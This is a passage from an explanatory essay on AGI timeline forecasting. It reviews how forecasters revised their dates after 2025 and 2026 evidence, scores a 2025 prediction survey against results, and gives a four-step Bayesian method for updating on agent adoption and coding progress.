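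The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's study was their biggest single reason, because it implied that AI was already speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

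These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for a slowdown. They also depend heavily on one study whose key evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and describes the people most alarmed by it as a small circle whose premises remain hotly contested. Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on real work contradict the project's forecasts, and that the gap is growing.

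In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the forecasters were mostly catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. This is plausible, but forecasters had some reason to wait for evidence from METR, because it doesn't sell AI models. At least Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had given progress this fast only about a 4% chance.

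Hardly any of this concerned general agents. The project lengthened and then shortened its timelines because of evidence about coding and research inside AI companies, and its stated reasons don't include whether anyone used ChatGPT Agent. The press was slow to notice the shift to earlier dates, and The Observer (2026) was still reporting after the April update that the project expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

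### Did 2025 fall short of what forecasters expected?

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on the subject. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were young, and half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were more likely than most people to overestimate progress in 2025.

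| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (short tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
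| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although some were easier than they look. About when the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and some respondents knew this.

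SWE-bench was the only benchmark on which forecasters expected too much, possibly because the test was flawed. Epoch doubted this explanation, estimating that 5–10% of SWE-bench problems had errors. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which The Decoder reported, found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems that models most often failed. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a score of 80.9% may have been near the highest possible.

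Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion total included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

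These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that 2025 as a whole fell short. People who expected rapid progress were about right on ability, and their forecasts were far too low on revenue, the best single measure of whether customers found AI useful. The shortfall was in the use of general agents, which the survey had no question about. Its closest question was about OSWorld, on which AI beat the forecast by more than 12 points in the same year that ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users. OSWorld's tasks are very short, so agents could improve at them faster than expected and still be too unreliable for errands.

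We can't tell from the survey who is right about AGI, though, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch explains that people often agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree on what the scores mean, and this disagreement is the main difference between Lifland and Erdil.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked a wider set of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. For example, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue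 by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. Todd had argued for short timelines himself and chose which forecasts to score, so his list may favour forecasts that were too low. He includes some that held up, such as his own view that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

His most surprising comparison is with *AI 2027*. He cites the project's own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI's abilities improved more slowly than in the scenario, but sales grew faster, which is the opposite of what one would expect if slow adoption were the main thing holding AI back.

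Todd found that mainly company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when they promised something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. By the same ratio, a promise made in January 2025 for the end of that year would come true between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Coding agents arrived at the early end of that range, and a year remains for general agents to arrive within it.

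## How far should one disappointing year move a forecast?

AI agents' disappointing results in 2025 justified a modest change to most AGI forecasts, and a large change only to forecasts of AGI within two or three years. A forecaster can work out the size of the change in four steps. The probabilities in the examples are illustrative unless a named forecaster published them.

### Step 1: Split the date in two

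First name the milestone. Then write its date as the year when the ability will exist plus the lag until people use it.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI that can do most cognitive work to exist in 2030. AI companies would use it for their own research almost at once, so the lag there is close to zero. The rest of the economy takes eight years. The table shows how the two dates respond to different lessons from 2025:

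| What the forecaster concludes | AI automates AI research | AI transforms the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2030 | 2038 |
| The lag outside the laboratories is three years longer | 2030 | 2041 |
| The ability will arrive three years later | 2033 | 2041 |

Evidence about the lag changes the economic date but not the research date. The last two rows have the same economic date, so if a forecaster publishes only "2041", readers can't tell whether 2025 changed the forecaster's view of AI or of how quickly offices adopt it. This separation is slightly oversimplified, because a long lag could also delay the ability itself if AI companies run short of revenue around 2030.

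Which date matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures respond to what a model can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Low use of agents in offices is therefore a poor reason to delay security testing. Labour policy can respond to measured effects on jobs, although governments need years to prepare the programmes.

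### Step 2: Compare the year with your own earlier forecast

A company's missed promise should change your forecast only as far as you believed the promise. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, Anthropic is the only AI company with an official AGI date. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Suppose early 2027 passes without it:

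- A forecaster who gave AGI a 5% chance by then and 50% by 2035 should now give it 47% by 2035.
- A forecaster who trusted the company, and gave AGI 50% by then and 70% by 2035, should now give it 40% by 2035.

The same miss costs the first forecaster 3 points and the second 30.

*AI 2027* predicted that the personal-assistant agents of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage". Anyone who shared that forecast had no reason to revise it when most of ChatGPT Agent's users left. The prediction wasn't bold, since it came out in April 2025, when OpenAI's earlier browsing agent was already available. But it shows that some people with short timelines didn't expect 2025 to go the way company leaders said.

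Eli Lifland and his colleagues checked the rest of the scenario in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Anyone can copy their method, which is to write down a detailed path, wait, estimate how fast events moved compared with that path, and stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to match.

Lifland and his colleagues found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

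The 65% depends on how they averaged. They averaged several categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less useful sign of progress than what the models can do. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would bring the period forward by seven months to a year. A forecaster who copies the method should choose the weights before seeing the results.

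### Step 3: Apply Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the change once you have estimated how likely the observation was if your hypothesis is true and how likely it was if the hypothesis is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, where odds are the chance that the hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false.

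Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1, on "short timelines", meaning AGI before 2035, and then observes that few people used general agents in 2025.

- If low use had a 0.6 chance under short timelines and 0.9 under long ones, the odds fall to 0.67 and the probability to 40%.
- If low use had only a 0.2 chance under short timelines, the odds fall to 0.22 and the probability to 18%.

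These two forecasters agree about what happened in 2025 and that low use was very likely if AGI is far away, but they disagree about how likely low use was if AGI is near.

The loss of ChatGPT Agent's subscribers suggests that the agents fell short, but that isn't enough to justify 0.2. Poor agents in 2025 are easy to reconcile with AGI in 2032, so the forecaster would have to argue that good general agents should come seven years before AGI. For AGI in 2027, the same argument is much more convincing. Splitting short timelines in two shows the difference:

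| AGI arrives | Probability before | Chance of low use in 2025 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 20% | 0.3 | 8% |
| 2028–2034 | 30% | 0.8 | 32% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 50% | 0.9 | 60% |

The first two rows average to the 0.6 used above, and the chance of AGI before 2035 again falls to 40%. The entire drop comes from the first row. One disappointing year is strong evidence against AGI two years later but hardly any evidence against AGI in the early 2030s.

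Coding progress was fast in 2025. If the chance of that was 0.8 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones, it doubles the odds of short timelines and raises the forecaster's probability of them from 40% to 57%, which is higher than at the start.

A ratio of 2 may be too high, though. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters with short and long timelines predicted 2025's benchmark scores about equally well, which suggests a ratio closer to 1. The multiplication also has to use the probability of fast coding progress given that general agents had disappointed. A sceptic who thinks AI improves quickly only at work that programs can check would have predicted both results. A ratio of 1.2 would move the forecaster from 40% to 44%.

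The ratio also helps check claims that a forecast fits the data. In March 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Wiblin quotes, wrote that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". That is a good reason not to rule them out, but longer timelines may fit the trends equally well, in which case the trends are not evidence for either over the other.

The 50% starting point is the weakest number in the calculation. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, since it hasn't arrived, and cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters also seem to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. That can be a bad habit, but it can also be consistent, because someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of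 arriving in any given year will always have a median 20 years away.

Given this doubt, it makes sense to run the calculation from several starting probabilities. With the 0.6 and 0.9 above, a forecaster who sees low use would move from 20% to 14%, or from 80% to 73%. The size of the change is less controversial than the resulting probability.

### Step 4: Count each fact once, and let friction fail

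If a forecaster reads three articles about low adoption and applies the likelihood ratio of 0.67 for each one, the probability falls from 50% to 23%. But the articles may all describe the same fact, in which case the ratio applies only once and the probability falls to 40%.

MediaPost's *AI Is Growing or Stalling Both Are True* shows how easily this happens. It presents the Census dip in large firms' AI use and MIT's 5% figure together as signs of a slowdown. Both figures describe how firms were using AI around mid-2025, and neither was sound.

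How much a second report should move a forecast depends on how surprising it is given the first. If one survey has already found low use, another will probably find it too. The chance is perhaps 0.95 if timelines are short and 0.97 if they are long, so the second survey lowers the forecast for short timelines by about half a percentage point.

Optimists can make the same mistake with testimonials. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If most users share that bias, testimonials from twenty enthusiastic programmers are only slightly better evidence than a testimonial from one.

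A forecaster who has already counted the evidence from 2025 shouldn't lengthen their forecast again just because the Metaculus forecast got longer. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models as a reason for confidence that AGI is getting closer. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

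The opposite mistake is to use friction to explain away every disappointment. Before 2025, a forecaster with the numbers in step 3 should have put the chance of low use at 75%. Low use would lower the forecast from 50% to 40%, and high use would raise it to 80%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 50%. It must always equal the original forecast, because otherwise the forecaster could predict which way the forecast would move and should already have moved it.

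So if high use of general agents would have been good evidence for AGI soon, low use must be at least some evidence against it. Someone who thinks friction made low use equally likely under short and long timelines would stay at 50% after a year of low use, but should also have stayed there if use had been high.

A forecaster can stay honest by writing down beforehand what would count against friction as the explanation. For example, if friction is holding agents back, at least half of the people who try a consumer agent should still use it three months later, a test ChatGPT Agent would have failed.

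You can do the same for long timelines. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of distant AGI would need revising if AI could complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. They don't want governments to attach automatic responses to such thresholds, because AI has passed many striking ones while people argued about what they meant. This matters less for a private forecaster, since nobody else has to agree on what the threshold means.

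The most useful tests are for things that would be surprising if AGI were far away. Wiblin says he would update if a model solving a maths problem suddenly saw the whole problem in a new way, because developers don't directly train models to do that and even the best mathematicians rarely manage it.

### Trying the steps on 2025

Using step 3's milder numbers, a forecaster who began 2025 at 50% should have ended between 44% and 57% after accounting for both low use and fast coding progress. A forecaster who thought low use had only a 0.2 chance if timelines were short would have ended between 21% and 31%.

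Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which used AI that can fully automate AI research as its milestone. He had thought very fast progress was possible in 2025 because he had seen reasonably good arguments for it. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

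He lowered his chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change implies a likelihood ratio of about a half. Of the ten points he removed from the years before 2029, he moved half to the next four years and half to later ones. As in the table above, the probability fell most for the nearest dates. He based these changes on task length and training methods, and didn't mention how many people used agents.

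He also expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's larger set of tasks, that rate gives about seven and a half hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The measurement is very uncertain, but under step 2 it was a reason to reverse part of the August change.

### Trying them on the reversal of 2026

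In July 2026 Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence item by item and said its effect on a forecast depends on "what you were personally predicting". METR's horizons had kept doubling every four months, which impressed many people but didn't change his forecast, because he had expected it. An OpenAI model's original result in mathematics left him unsure, partly because OpenAI hadn't said how much computing it used on such problems.

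One item made him expect AGI later, which was that AI was still bad at messy work. Five made him expect it sooner:

- Very useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- Revenue grew even faster than he had expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research.
- Mythos's training run brought abilities forward by about three months.
- Letting models think for longer cost less than he had believed.

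Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year. In January he would have been shocked by full automation of AI research in 2027. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028, though he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

Step 4 matters here because the first three items on his list overlap. Better coding agents brought in much of the revenue and did much of the work that Anthropic reported. If each of the five items is 1.5 times as likely when AGI is near as when it is far off, and the failure at messy work is 1.5 times as likely when AGI is far off, counting all six separately moves a forecaster from 50% to 84%. Counting the first three as one item moves the forecaster from 50% to 69%.

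The reversal also makes it harder to defend the disputed number in step 3, which gives low use in 2025 only a 0.2 chance if AGI was near. Many programmers distrusted coding agents until weeks before the take-off that December. General agents haven't taken off yet, and each further year of low use should count for more than the last, because a forecaster who expects AGI before 2035 has fewer years left in which general agents could improve.

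Large swings can be a sign of overreaction. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. From 50%, that limit is 0.25. If a forecaster went from 50% to 18% over low use and back up to 57% over coding agents, the squared changes total about 0.25, yet the forecaster is about as uncertain as at the start. Going from 50% to 40% to 57% gives a total of about 0.04. A single forecaster can exceed the limit through bad luck, but a whole field that exceeds it is probably overreacting. The January version of Wiblin's account, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, describes AI as getting "a bit more useful every month for years now", while opinion about it swung from one extreme to the other.
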